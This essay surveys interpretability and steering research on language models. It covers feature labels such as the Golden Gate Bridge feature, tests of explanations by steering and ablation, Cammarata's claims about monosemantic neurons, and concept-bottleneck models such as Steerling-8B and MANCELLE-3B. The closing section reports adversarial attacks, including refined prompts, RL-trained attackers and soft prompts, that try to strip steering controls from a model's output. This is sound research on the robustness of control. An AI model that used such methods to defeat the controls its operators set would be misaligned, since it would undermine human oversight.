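The usual objection to the label "Golden Gate Bridge" is that it often doesn't fit texts that activate the feature only weakly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates, by eye from Anthropic's graph, that the label fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations. The post compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid", a name based on a real but extreme case.

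A label based on a feature's strongest examples can be accurate for those examples but misleading for the rest. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens. On 80 of them, the text is about the bridge and the feature's average level is 20. On the other 920, the text is about something else and the average is 1. Someone who reads the 40 strongest examples will see only text about the bridge. But someone who assumes the text is about the bridge whenever the feature is active will be wrong 92% of the time.

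One commenter on the post argues that strong activations should count for more, because removing them harms a model's predictions more than removing weak ones. Weighted by level, the bridge accounts for 80 × 20 = 1,600 of the 2,520 units of activity in the example, or 63%. This is a good defence of the label for steering, which uses high levels, but it helps less with explaining ordinary replies, in which the feature may be only weakly active. The commenter also accepts that weak activations have some effect.

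The post illustrates the difference with the feature for code errors. Amplifying that feature might work well, but a system that shut a model down whenever the feature became active would raise many false alarms. With a higher threshold, the system would raise fewer false alarms but miss some real errors.

Weak activity might reflect a second function, a faint connection to the bridge, or noise that has no effect on later layers. To find out, researchers have to examine the full range of activity. *Curve Detectors*, an early study of the image-recognition model InceptionV1, sorted images by how strongly they activated certain units. The images with the weakest activations showed edges and angles, which are a natural extension of curves, so the label still fit. For the bridge feature, the LessWrong post proposes searching a large collection of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge"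 and recording how active the feature is each time. If the feature is often inactive, the model must have another way of representing the bridge.

Other labels have turned out to oversimplify what a feature responds to. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that researchers took to mean "God". Closer inspection might show that such a feature responds to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

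It is also unclear whether a feature belongs to the model or to the dictionary. The LessWrong post lists 22 safety-related features that Anthropic reported from its 1-million-feature dictionary, and finds counterparts for only seven among those reported from the 34-million-feature dictionary. This comparison probably overstates the problem, since Anthropic's lists may not have been complete, and another commenter expected to find more matches in the full dictionary. But if a feature disappears when someone trains a larger dictionary on the same model, it is hard to call the feature the model's own way of representing the concept.

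### Judging explanations by what they change

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, use steering to test explanations of a model's features. If a feature encodes references to Paris, they reason, then increasing it should produce more references to Paris. They use the success rate to measure both whether an explanation is correct and whether it is useful for control.

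They tested four methods of interpreting hidden states. Two were sparse autoencoders and linear probes. The third, the logit lens, treats a hidden state from the middle of the model as if it were the final one and calculates which words it already favours. The tuned lens does the same after a learned correction. Bhalla and colleagues write all four in roughly the same form:

z = hD

Here h is the hidden state, D is the method's dictionary, and each number in z measures how strongly one readable feature is present. For a logit lens, each feature is a word in the model's vocabulary. Steering changes one number in z and uses an approximate inverse of D to turn the result back into a hidden state, h′. With autoencoders and lenses, steering sets the chosen number to α times the largest number in z, so any α above 1 makes the chosen feature the strongest. With probes, it adds the probe's direction.

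The same α can produce edits of very different sizes in different methods, so the edits were compared by their relative size, |h′ − h| / |h|. An edit of relative size 0.5 moves the hidden state by half of that state's original length.

The test was deliberately easy. The ten topics were words or phrases such as "coffee", "chess", "yoga" and "San Francisco", and an edit succeeded if the word or phrase appeared in the next 30 tokens. The 210 prompts were open-ended, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished", so almost any topic could fit. The models were GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. An LLM judge rated the coherence of the text, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94.

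The logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%, at strengths that kept coherence close to normal. Autoencoders, probes and difference-in-means directions generally needed larger edits and reduced coherence more for the same success rate. Asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than any of these methods, except on GPT-2 small, which can't follow instructions. Bhalla and colleagues also tried three harder targets: religious references, gendered language and replies in French. Prompting again generally did best, and no other method worked consistently across models and concepts.

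The probes steered poorly even though every one classified its test texts with 100% accuracy, another example of the gap between detecting a concept and steering with it. One autoencoder feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes encoded beans instead, so steering with it produced the word "coffee" only some of the time. Reading the texts that activated the feature hadn't revealed the mistake in the label.

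The lenses' success is harder to interpret. A logit-lens edit for "yoga" changes the hidden state to raise the score of the word "yoga", and the test checks for that same word. Success shows that the edit affects the output, but it may be weak evidence of how the model represents yoga as an activity.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared the directions in which the methods moved the hidden state. Autoencoder edits were nearly at right angles to lens edits for the same topic, even when both worked. So a direction can produce text about yoga without being the only one that does. Suppose the model writes about yoga whenever p + q is above 5, where p and q are the amounts of two directions at right angles. If both start at 0, adding 6 to either will make the model write about yoga. If ordinary text about yoga has p = 6 and q = 0, only the first direction helps to explain that text, but the steering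 experiment can't show this because both directions work.

The two directions might represent yoga in different ways. Bhalla and colleagues speculate that autoencoders and probes mostly capture what the text has been about, while lenses capture which word comes next. "v represents C" could mean either, and only the second meaning gives much reason to expect steering with v to produce text about C.

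### What does the direction do at its usual strength?

Even if the bridge feature is correctly labeled, clamping it to ten times its highest recorded level doesn't show what it does at the levels it normally reaches. A large dose of caffeine can keep someone awake, but that doesn't mean caffeine is why they were awake last night. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that their edited hidden states may be unlike any the model produces on its own.

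Pushing a unit strongly can produce behaviour with no obvious connection to its usual role. A neuron, one of the model's own computing units, reads a hidden state, produces a single number and adds a corresponding amount of a fixed direction back to the hidden state. *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of a model's 442,368 neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" after each push. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. These replies don't establish that all the neurons involved normally store or suppress these identities.

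The most direct way to find out what a direction normally does is to remove it. Take the chatbot that recommended a hamster without any steering. Suppose the logit of "hamster" was 2 higher than that of "dog", and the hidden state contained an amount a of the cost direction v, compared with an average of ā in ordinary conversations about pets. Removing the excess gives

h ← h − (a − ā)v

If the gap between the logits falls from 2 to 1.2, "hamster" goes from 7.4 times as likely as "dog" to 3.3 times, so the cost direction contributed. Some researchers set the amount to zero instead, but zero can be an unusual value. Templeton and colleagues set a feature for code errors to minus five times its maximum. That goes well beyond removing the feature, because an autoencoder feature never falls below zero on its own.

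Another option is to swap in a level from a different conversation. The company could ask the same question with "money is no object" added, measure the new level a′, and use it in the original run:

h ← h + (a′ − a)v

Both levels occurred naturally, so the edit is less likely to push the model into a state it would never reach on its own. If the recommendation moves towards a dog, the direction probably carries information about cost that the model uses.

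Neither test is foolproof. *ObserverBench* (2026) notes that interactions between parts of a model can hide or inflate the effects of swapping one of them. If cost influences the reply through two directions and either is enough, removing only one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. If the model needs both, removing either one eliminates the whole effect, so each looks fully responsible.

The tests also need controls, because removing any direction might change the recommendation a little. The company should repeat the test with random directions, but other real features are a stricter control, since Ong and colleagues found that models barely respond to random directions. McKenzie and colleagues used this kind of control when they removed the features involved in self-correction. They could then say that those features contributed to about a quarter of the successful corrections, a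 much more precise claim than steering alone would have supported.

Finally, researchers should predict the results before running the test. With millions of features and many strengths to choose from, someone who searches long enough will find an edit that seems to support almost any explanation. The company might predict that removing the cost direction will change the advice for a user who is worried about rent, but not for one who is allergic to fur. If the advice changes for both, the direction probably represents something broader, such as practicality.

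Good control can't replace these tests. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) proposes six criteria for judging an intervention, including whether the effect grows with strength, whether it reverses when the sign does, whether other behaviour stays the same, and whether the intervention works on new inputs. These are sensible criteria for control, but a direction could meet all of them and still play no part in the replies the model writes without steering.

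Some researchers test explanations more directly. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for small groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. In general, a group is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour without the neurons around it. On 10.3% of new prompts, groups of at most 128 neurons passed both tests within at least one layer. These groups supported behaviours such as grammatical agreement, fixed phrases, copying and arithmetic. This is evidence about how the model works, but it leaves nearly 90% of prompts without such a compact explanation.

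### Does each neuron have one job?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Many neurons responded to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. A well-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by having unrelated concepts share them.

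Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026 that this was mostly a misreading. He works at Goodfire, which makes Auto Steer, and had helped establish the view he now rejects. He thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that appears in both. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

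According to Cammarata, a neuron usually starts by responding to one pattern and adds related ones as training continues. One neuron responded first to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of examples might think the combination was arbitrary.

His main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. It counts "neuron poles", apparently treating a neuron's positive and negative responses separately:

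| What Cammarata reports | Share of neuron poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, but has left the details for a companion paper.

According to a footnote, the figures depend on how one treats weak activations, which was also the difficulty with the bridge label. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it has one function or several depends on how broadly one defines a function. Cammarata himself advises against reading much into a single score.

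He also returned to GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model in which his 2023 project had interpreted only 1.7% of neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The sampling error, about four percentage points, is too small to explain the increase. But his tools have improved, and he may be using a looser standard for what counts as one meaning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, and they come from different models.

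Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made the most specific criticisms. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he found the work interesting but said it didn't significantly change the big picture. He thought that Cammarata defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still looked polysemantic. He also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete understanding. The Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which could contribute to a dangerous plan when active together with a neuron for socks.

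Others doubt how much the essay proves. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. That can be true even if most neurons have readable labels, because labelling individual neurons doesn't explain how they work together.

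Recent reviews partly support Cammarata on superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models and that polysemantic neurons alone don't prove it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that such neurons also appear in models with spare capacity. But it also says that nobody has measured how much each possible cause of polysemanticity contributes in a trained model, so reinterpreting one famous neuron can't settle why neurons are polysemantic.

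Many neurons are probably more coherent than researchers had thought. The 90% figure is much less certain, because an ingenious person can find a common theme in almost any list. In an invented example from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, a neuron responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, and the suggested theme is that all of them come from Italy. Researchers could test such a theme by using it to predict whether the neuron will respond to other Italian products.

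### What would readable neurons change for steering?

If Cammarata is right, an operator could steer the model's own neurons instead of features from a separately trained dictionary. The steered unit would clearly be part of the model, and there would be no reconstruction error. Researchers could also test an explanation by switching the neuron off. Hyperdimensional imagines developers turning down the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deception.

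Controlling deception by turning neurons up or down would require a neuron, or a manageable group of them, that corresponds to deception. Cammarata expects deception to have a finer structure that researchers will have to work out. He also thinks of neurons less as nouns than as gates that let some information through and block the rest. If so, turning one up could have very different effects depending on what else is active, and an operator would need to know how the gates combine.

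Amplifying a neuron with one clear job would still have side effects. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, but its hidden states contain only 1,600 numbers, so at most 1,600 of the directions that the neurons write to can be at right angles to one another. Amplifying one neuron would therefore also change how far the hidden state points along other neurons' directions. Someone would still have to test how amplifying the neuron changes the text, whatever its label.

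### Why did the chatbot recommend a hamster?

Suppose a customer asks the pet company why its unsteered chatbot recommended a hamster. If the company knows only that amplifying the model's cost direction produces thrifty advice, it can say that the model can respond to that direction. The direction can therefore affect the output rather than merely accompany talk of money, which makes it a good candidate for a removal test. But this doesn't show that the direction led to the hamster recommendation, which the model may have made because the customer lives in a small flat.

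The company would have to run that test on the original reply before it could say that cost played a part, and even then cost might be only a small part of the reason.

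## Can a model be built with concepts as its controls?

Developers have built language models with labelled concepts as controls, and the controls change the text. But building labelled concepts into a model doesn't guarantee that its text will follow them. Steerling-8B, for example, responded unreliably to its concepts until Guide Labs trained it to respond to them. The controls that have best withstood attack come from a model without a concept bottleneck.

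### The concept bottleneck

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020, for classification. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes it, one part of the model turns the input x into scores c for human-readable concepts, and a second part predicts the answer y from those scores alone:

x → c → y

Suppose a model rates how well a pet suits a small flat as 5 − 3 × size − 2 × noise. A dog that scores 0.8 for size and 0.9 for noise gets a rating of 5 − 2.4 − 1.8 = 0.8. If its owner corrects the noise score to 0.1 because the dog never barks, the rating rises to 2.4. Anyone with the formula could have calculated this in advance, because the input affects the answer only through the two concepts. Training such a model requires examples labelled with each concept as well as the right answer.

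A few concepts can be enough for classification, but they can't determine every word of a text. In 2024, Ismail and colleagues therefore added a second, unlabeled channel for generative models to carry whatever the named concepts leave out.

In 2025, Sun and colleagues brought the bottleneck to text generation with the concept bottleneck large language model (CB-LLM). It generates text through readable units, which a user can change to steer the output. Its concept sets were small and specific to each dataset, such as world, sport, business and technology for news stories. Sun and colleagues steered only one attribute at a time, as Bing and Shao (2026) note in *The Illusion of Control*. On Yelp reviews, where the attribute is positive or negative sentiment, CB-LLM scored 0.95 out of 1.

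### Labelling a trillion tokens

Steerling-8B applies the same idea to a general-purpose model, which needs far more concepts. Guide Labs started with 6.6 million documents covering web pages, academic writing, mathematics and code, and split them into 44 million short chunks. A language model wrote about 500 million tags for the chunks. The company clustered, filtered and merged the tags into 33,732 concepts, including broad themes, narrow technical topics and tones of writing. It then trained a smaller model to assign these concepts to all 11 billion chunks of the pretraining data.

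Here researchers choose the names first and training has to produce directions that fit them, whereas with a sparse autoencoder they find a direction first and then look for a name. Training may only partly succeed. If the variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, a problem called concept leakage, then changing it will have effects that the label doesn't suggest.

### Splitting each prediction

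Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, so it learns to restore masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts fully masked, and at each step the model fills in the position it predicts with the highest confidence.

The concept module sits between the last layer and the output. It splits the hidden state h at each position into three parts:

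h = k̂ + û + ε

The known part, k̂, comes from the labelled concepts. Each concept i has a learned direction Kᵢ, and the model computes an activity kᵢ between 0 and 1 for it, so that k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …. The unknown part, û, has the same form but uses 101,196 concepts that the model learned without labels. The residual, ε, is the rest of h. In the later stages of training, Guide Labs limited each prediction to the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones.

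The logit of a word y is the product of h with that word's output vector W_y, so it splits in the same way:

logit of y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

If the concept of cost has an activity of 0.8, and the product of its direction with the output vector for "cheap" is 2.5, the concept adds 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 to the logit of "cheap". Removing this contribution at this point, while leaving the other two parts unchanged, lowers the logit by exactly 2.

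The three parts always add up to h because the residual is defined as whatever remains after the first two. A logit of 10 could split into 6, 3 and 1, or into 100, −60 and −30, and both splits would be exact. Exactness alone therefore doesn't make the split a useful explanation. The labels also have to be accurate, and the labelled part has to account for a good share of the prediction. Guide Labs lists both as separate requirements. It also says it doesn't claim to make the whole model understandable, and ordinary, opaque layers determine how active each concept is.

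Steerling-8B offers two other kinds of attribution. It finds which words of the prompt mattered by moving each token's input vector in small steps from the mask token's vector to the real one and adding up the effect on the logit. The mask token is a sensible starting point because it marked missing information throughout training. The model finds related training data by searching the labelled chunks for those most similar to the output. The company says these chunks are similar to the output but did not necessarily cause it.

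### What training rewards

Four losses shape the model. The first is the ordinary loss for restoring masked tokens. The second, the concept loss, compares the predicted concepts with the labels. A label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, so the model first combines its predictions for the chunk's masked tokens:

k(chunk) = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Here k₁, k₂ and so on are the activities of one concept at successive tokens. Activities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. A high activity at a single token is enough to satisfy the label.

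The third loss trains the unknown part to reproduce what is left of h after subtracting the correct known concepts, which keeps the residual small. The fourth penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that the unlabelled concepts don't duplicate the labelled ones.

Guide Labs also had to stop the model from encoding extra information in the labelled concepts, so early in pretraining it replaced the predicted concepts with the correct ones before they reached the output. It then gradually did this less often. In a test on a smaller model, phasing out the correct concepts entirely during pretraining left general ability unchanged, but the score for how well concept directions matched their labels fell from about 3.7 to 2.6 on a scale of 1 to 5.

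### How much do the labelled concepts explain?

Guide Labs measures how much of a prediction passes through concepts with a score called concept contribution:

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

The average score was 0.876 before instruction tuning and 0.893 after it. The score doesn't measure how much of a prediction someone could read or edit by name, because it also counts the unknown concepts, which have no human-readable names and outnumber the labelled ones three to one. If the labelled, unknown and residual contributions were 7.8, 1 and 1.2, the score would be 0.88. It would also be 0.88 if they were 1, 7.8 and 1.2, although labelled concepts would then account for only a tenth of the total.

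The score also doesn't account for contributions that cancel out. If the known concepts contribute 5 to a logit, the unknown ones −5 and the residual 1, the concept contribution is 10/11, or 0.91. But the logit is 1, the same as the residual alone would give.

When Guide Labs trained a small model without the residual, concept contribution rose to 1 by definition, but the model became clearly worse at predicting text. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell from about 36% to 31%, and the company kept the residual.

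### What does the bottleneck cost?

The concept module makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. With the same list of concepts, it would make up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters and less than 1% of the largest models, because the rest of the model grows faster than the module.

Any loss of ability is harder to measure. Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged 57.8%. Guide Labs uses this comparison to claim that Steerling-8B is within about 10% of models trained with 2 to 16 times more compute. The best of the six, OLMo 2 7B, scored 67.3%. The gap was larger after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, about a quarter below the 45.4% average of five other instruction-tuned models. The concepts may not have caused either gap, because the models also differ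 in training data and compute.

Guide Labs' scaling experiments are a fairer test, since they compare models that differ only in whether they have the concept module. The company trained both versions of an ordinary next-token model and of its diffusion model across a thousandfold range of compute. It then fitted the best loss reached with each amount of compute, C, to the curve

loss = a × C^α

For next-token models, α was −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them, so ten times more compute lowered the loss by about 13% and 15% respectively. For diffusion models, α was −0.053 without concepts and −0.072 with them. The models with concepts therefore seem to benefit more from extra compute, but Guide Labs points out that the smallest of them had a list of concepts too large for their size. This raised their loss and accounts for part of the faster improvement. The results are good evidence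 that any increase in loss from adding concepts doesn't grow with scale over this range. The most direct test for Steerling-8B would be to compare it with an otherwise identical model trained on the same data without the module.

Four measures of interpretability also improved with compute: concept contribution, concept loss, independence loss (the correlation between known and unknown parts), and alignment. For alignment, an LLM judge rates from 1 to 5 how well a concept's label matches the words its direction promotes. This is useful for steering because it tests the label against the direction's effect on the output.

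Guide Labs used the small models to predict three of these measures for Steerling-8B in two ways, once from compute alone and once from model size and amount of data:

| Measure | Better when | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and data | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Alignment | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

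The company's claim that independence loss turned out better than predicted holds for the first prediction but not for the second, which used the formula that fitted the small models better. Instruction tuning then raised the loss from 1.55 to 2.86, so the known and unknown parts overlapped more in the tuned model.

The fourth measure, concept loss, was 0.002, as both formulas predicted. This is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. If ten were present, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would score about 0.003, so the low loss alone doesn't show that the model identifies concepts well.

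### Turning a concept up or down

To amplify concept c, Steerling-8B rescales its direction to length 1, which gives e, and adds it to the hidden state at every masked position:

h ← h + γe

It repeats this at a chosen layer and every layer after it. Nguyen explains that editing only the masked positions protects quality, because the edit stops affecting a position once the model has filled it in.

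The strength γ depends on the concept. If adding e to the final hidden state would raise the logit of the concept's most favoured word by 0.5, and the operator wants a rise of 4, γ is 8. If adding e would raise that logit by 2, γ for the same target is 2. Setting γ this way puts different concepts on a common scale, which a raw steering strength doesn't do.

However, the calculation is for an edit at the output, and Steerling-8B makes its edits earlier. It adds the direction several times, and each layer transforms the result, so the final change in the logit may not be 4.

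Guide Labs could have amplified concepts at the bottleneck instead, where the arithmetic is exact, but an edit there couldn't adapt to the context. Operators therefore face the same trade-off with a built-in bottleneck as with an ordinary model.

Suppression uses two edits. The first is the same addition with a negative γ. The second changes the logits directly. If a is the product of e with a word's output vector, the word's logit changes by

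logit ← logit − s × max(0, a)

where s is the suppression strength. The max function is there because plain subtraction has an odd side effect. Suppose a is 2 for "publisher" and −1 for "problem", and s is 3. Subtracting s × a would lower "publisher" by 6 but raise "problem" by 3, although nobody asked for more problems. With the max function, "problem" stays where it was. Guide Labs saw this happen with a concept for academic and commercial publishing, where plain subtraction promoted "problem" and "breakpoints".

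The second edit still acts on words rather than meanings, so suppressing a concept for tenancy law could also lower the logit of "lease" in a sentence about leasing a car.

### Does Steerling-8B follow its concepts?

Nguyen tested amplification on 100 concepts, with 20 prompts for each. An LLM judge scored how strongly each text expressed the concept and how well written it was. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the average quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. These figures fit the scale in Guide Labs' later paper, where the judge scores both concept and quality as 0, 1 or 2.

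On that scale, a score of 1 means that the concept is present but weak, and the steered texts averaged 0.783. If every score was 0, 1 or 2, then between 22% and 61% of the texts didn't express the concept at all.

Nguyen also reports a harmonic mean of 0.997 and concludes that concept and quality both stayed high simultaneously. But 0.997 is the harmonic mean of the two averages:

2 / (1/0.783 + 1/1.371) = 0.997

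As in Arad and colleagues' tests, averaging each measure across texts before combining them can hide texts that failed on one measure, so 0.997 doesn't show that the same texts scored high on both concept and quality. For a different set of tests, the later paper reports 1.148 for the harmonic mean of the averages and 0.963 for the average of each text's harmonic mean.

That paper also compares steering with prompting. Guide Labs tested 72 concepts on a checkpoint from late in pretraining. The prompt was simply the concept's label and description, placed before the text. The last row shows steering after mid-training, a further 150 billion tokens of training that included practice data for steering:

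| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, prompted | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting but produced much worse text. Even after mid-training, steering only about matched prompting's score on the earlier checkpoint. Prompting was also a weak baseline, because the prompt was basic and the model had no instruction tuning. These results from Steerling-8B therefore give no reason yet to expect built-in concepts to control text better than a good prompt.

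In the pretrained checkpoint, roughly a third of concepts, apparently the rarer ones, never became active in the bottleneck, however strongly their directions were added to the hidden state. This was surprising because each concept had a label, a learned direction and a place on the path to the output. According to Guide Labs, the model had never learned what to do with added concept directions because nobody had added any during pretraining.

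This undercuts Nguyen's claim that steering is a direct consequence of the model's linear design. The design gave Guide Labs a direction for every concept, but the company had to train the model to respond to those directions. During mid-training it labelled individual tokens with the concepts they express, added the matching directions at those positions, and used two extra losses:

- −log k, which is low when the concept becomes active in the bottleneck
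- −log P, where P is the total probability of words typical of the concept

In a shorter comparison run, this training mainly improved the writing. It raised the average quality of steered text from 0.989 to 1.139 and the concept score only from 1.208 to 1.244, with almost no effect on general benchmarks. The two losses don't seem to require labelled concepts throughout pretraining, since −log P needs only a direction and a list of words. A conventional model trained to respond to its steering vectors might also improve, and comparing it with the bottleneck model would show how much the bottleneck adds.

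### Controls that fail without warning

Bing and Shao found a more complete failure when they extended CB-LLM to control several attributes of a review at once, such as sentiment, cuisine and tense. In their design, an encoder compresses a review into a short list of numbers, called the concept code, with a separate part for each attribute. Small classifiers check that each part contains the right attribute. An injector then converts the code into changes to the generator's hidden states at every layer.

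During training, the code comes from a real review, which the generator learns to reproduce. In use, the operator has only a request, such as "positive, past tense", and has to create a code from it. The obvious method is to adjust the code until the classifiers predict the requested attributes, which Bing and Shao call classifier inversion.

It satisfied the classifiers, and all the usual measures looked good throughout training, but it failed to control the text. On four models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, an independent classifier found the requested attributes in 41–47% of cases, compared with about 42.5% expected by chance. An LLM judge rated none of 20 of the generated texts as a fluent review.

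This happens because the inversion keeps lowering the classifier's loss even after the classifier is confident. With two options, the loss is log(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score of the requested option. At s = 3, the classifier is already 95% sure and the loss is 0.049. Stretching the code until s = 6 cuts the loss to 0.0025, so the search continues. The search has no constraint that keeps the code close to the codes of real reviews, which are the only ones the injector has learned to handle.

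Bing and Shao found that the inverted codes had strayed to 3.3 to 3.7 from the centre, on a scale where codes from real reviews were about 1 away. The injector magnified the difference. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, it changed the hidden state by 3.3 times the state's own length at the first layer and 85 times at the last. Louapre's best strength for the Eiffel Tower was only about half the length of a hidden state, so it isn't surprising that the text became incoherent with changes this much larger. Adding a penalty for straying raised accuracy to 57% on the smallest model and 53% on the Llama model, which supports this explanation.

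Their own solution is to use the average code. A small network g learns to predict the code from the requested attributes c by minimising

|g(c) − code of the review|²

over the training reviews. The best prediction under this loss is the average code of all reviews with those attributes, which lies well within the normal range. Averaging also removes the quirks of individual reviews, which varied more than the codes for different combinations of attributes did. On a test where half of the combinations were absent from training, three of the models scored 56–70% with average codes and 48–53% with inversion.

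This repairs the control, but the results are not exceptional. At the one model size that allows a fair comparison with published methods, average codes reached 61.5% on an unseen combination, while CTRL, a 2019 method that conditions the text on simple control codes, reached 68.3%.

The failure resembles the one in ordinary models, where linear probes detected concepts very well but worked very badly for steering. Building the classifiers into the model didn't close the gap between detection and steering. Steerling-8B doesn't use classifier inversion, so it doesn't have exactly this problem, but its unresponsive concepts had a similar cause, an edit unlike anything in the model's training. An operator who checks only the concept scores inside the model could miss both failures, so the finished text should be tested too.

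### A separate channel for control

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) used pretraining to teach their models to respond to steering. Their main model, MANCELLE-3B, receives, through a channel separate from the text, a description of what it is about to write.

A simplified case shows why this might help. Suppose the training data comes from Wikipedia and Reddit, and f is the source. An ordinary model has to guess f from the text so far:

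P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | text, f) × P(f | text), summed over both sources

Suppose "lol" has a probability of 0.1% on Wikipedia and 5% on Reddit. If the model assigns a 90% probability to Wikipedia and 10% to Reddit, "lol" has a probability of about 0.6%. A user who adds a few chatty sentences might shift the model to 90% Reddit, which raises "lol" to about 4.5%. If the operator supplies f directly, the formula no longer includes the model's guess about the source, so the user can't influence the output by changing that guess.

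MANCELLE-3B replaces the two sources with 844 controls. Castillo and colleagues took a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features from Google's Gemma 3 4B, discarded features that were unclear, too rare or too common, and merged similar ones. They cut the training documents into segments and recorded which controls were active in each. In training, the model is given some of the controls active in a segment and some that aren't, and learns to predict the segment. One network processes these controls. A second network, which writes the text, can draw on the first but can't change it. The researchers also spliced together segments from different documents, so that the preceding text would be a poor guide to the next segment and the controls a better one.

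In normal use, the model itself predicts the controls for the next segment. To steer it, an operator blends that prediction with the controls for the desired concept. The researchers derived the concept's controls from example texts by difference-in-means, or used a small trained network to translate a one-sentence description into controls.

In MANCELLE-3B, the text so far still affects each prediction directly, so the model isn't a concept bottleneck. Its controls can therefore change the output, but they don't explain it.

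On concepts and scoring from *AXBENCH*, MANCELLE-3B expressed concepts more strongly than Pythia 2.8B, an open model trained on a comparable amount of text. This held for all four standard methods used to steer Pythia: prompting, LoRA, difference-in-means and linear probes. MANCELLE-3B expressed concepts about as strongly as two much more capable models, Qwen 2.5 3B and SmolLM3 3B, did when prompted, but its replies were worse. The benchmark may favor MANCELLE-3B, since both the test concepts and the model's controls come from autoencoder features of Gemma models.

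As one baseline, Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia on the same steered conversations, with the concept stated in the prompt. This model expressed concepts more strongly than MANCELLE-3B. If nobody is trying to defeat the control, training a model to follow such prompts may be enough.

The separate channel's advantage appeared under attack. The attackers added text to the user's request to remove the concept from the reply while keeping the reply fluent. In the first attack, a language model proposed and refined the added text. In the second, reinforcement learning trained an attacker model for each concept. The third used soft prompts, which are input vectors that the attacker optimises directly and which needn't correspond to real words:

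| Method | Concept score kept, first attack | Concepts removed, second attack | Concept score kept, soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, controls from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81–91% |
| MANCELLE-3B, controls from a description | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81–92% |
| Pythia, fine-tuned to follow the concept in the prompt | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33–42% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, prompting | 26% | – | About half or less |
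| SmolLM3 3B, prompting | 19% | – | About half or less |

The fine-tuned Pythia model resisted the first attack almost as well as MANCELLE-3B but did far worse against the other two. Weak attacks can therefore make an ordinary prompt look nearly as secure as a separate channel.

These models differ in more than their control channels, so Castillo and colleagues also trained a 400-million-parameter version and a conventional model of nearly the same size, using the same data and recipe for both. After the attacks, the version with the control channel scored 1.25 to 1.50 out of 2 for concept, while the best method on the conventional model scored at most 0.83. This is the best evidence that the design itself makes control more robust, but it comes from a very small model.

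The protection covers only what a user can enter as input. Attackers who could edit the hidden states weakened MANCELLE-3B's steering about as much as they weakened ordinary steering. Castillo and colleagues also acknowledge that a user's text might manipulate the controls the model predicts for itself, although they expect this to require access to the model's internals.

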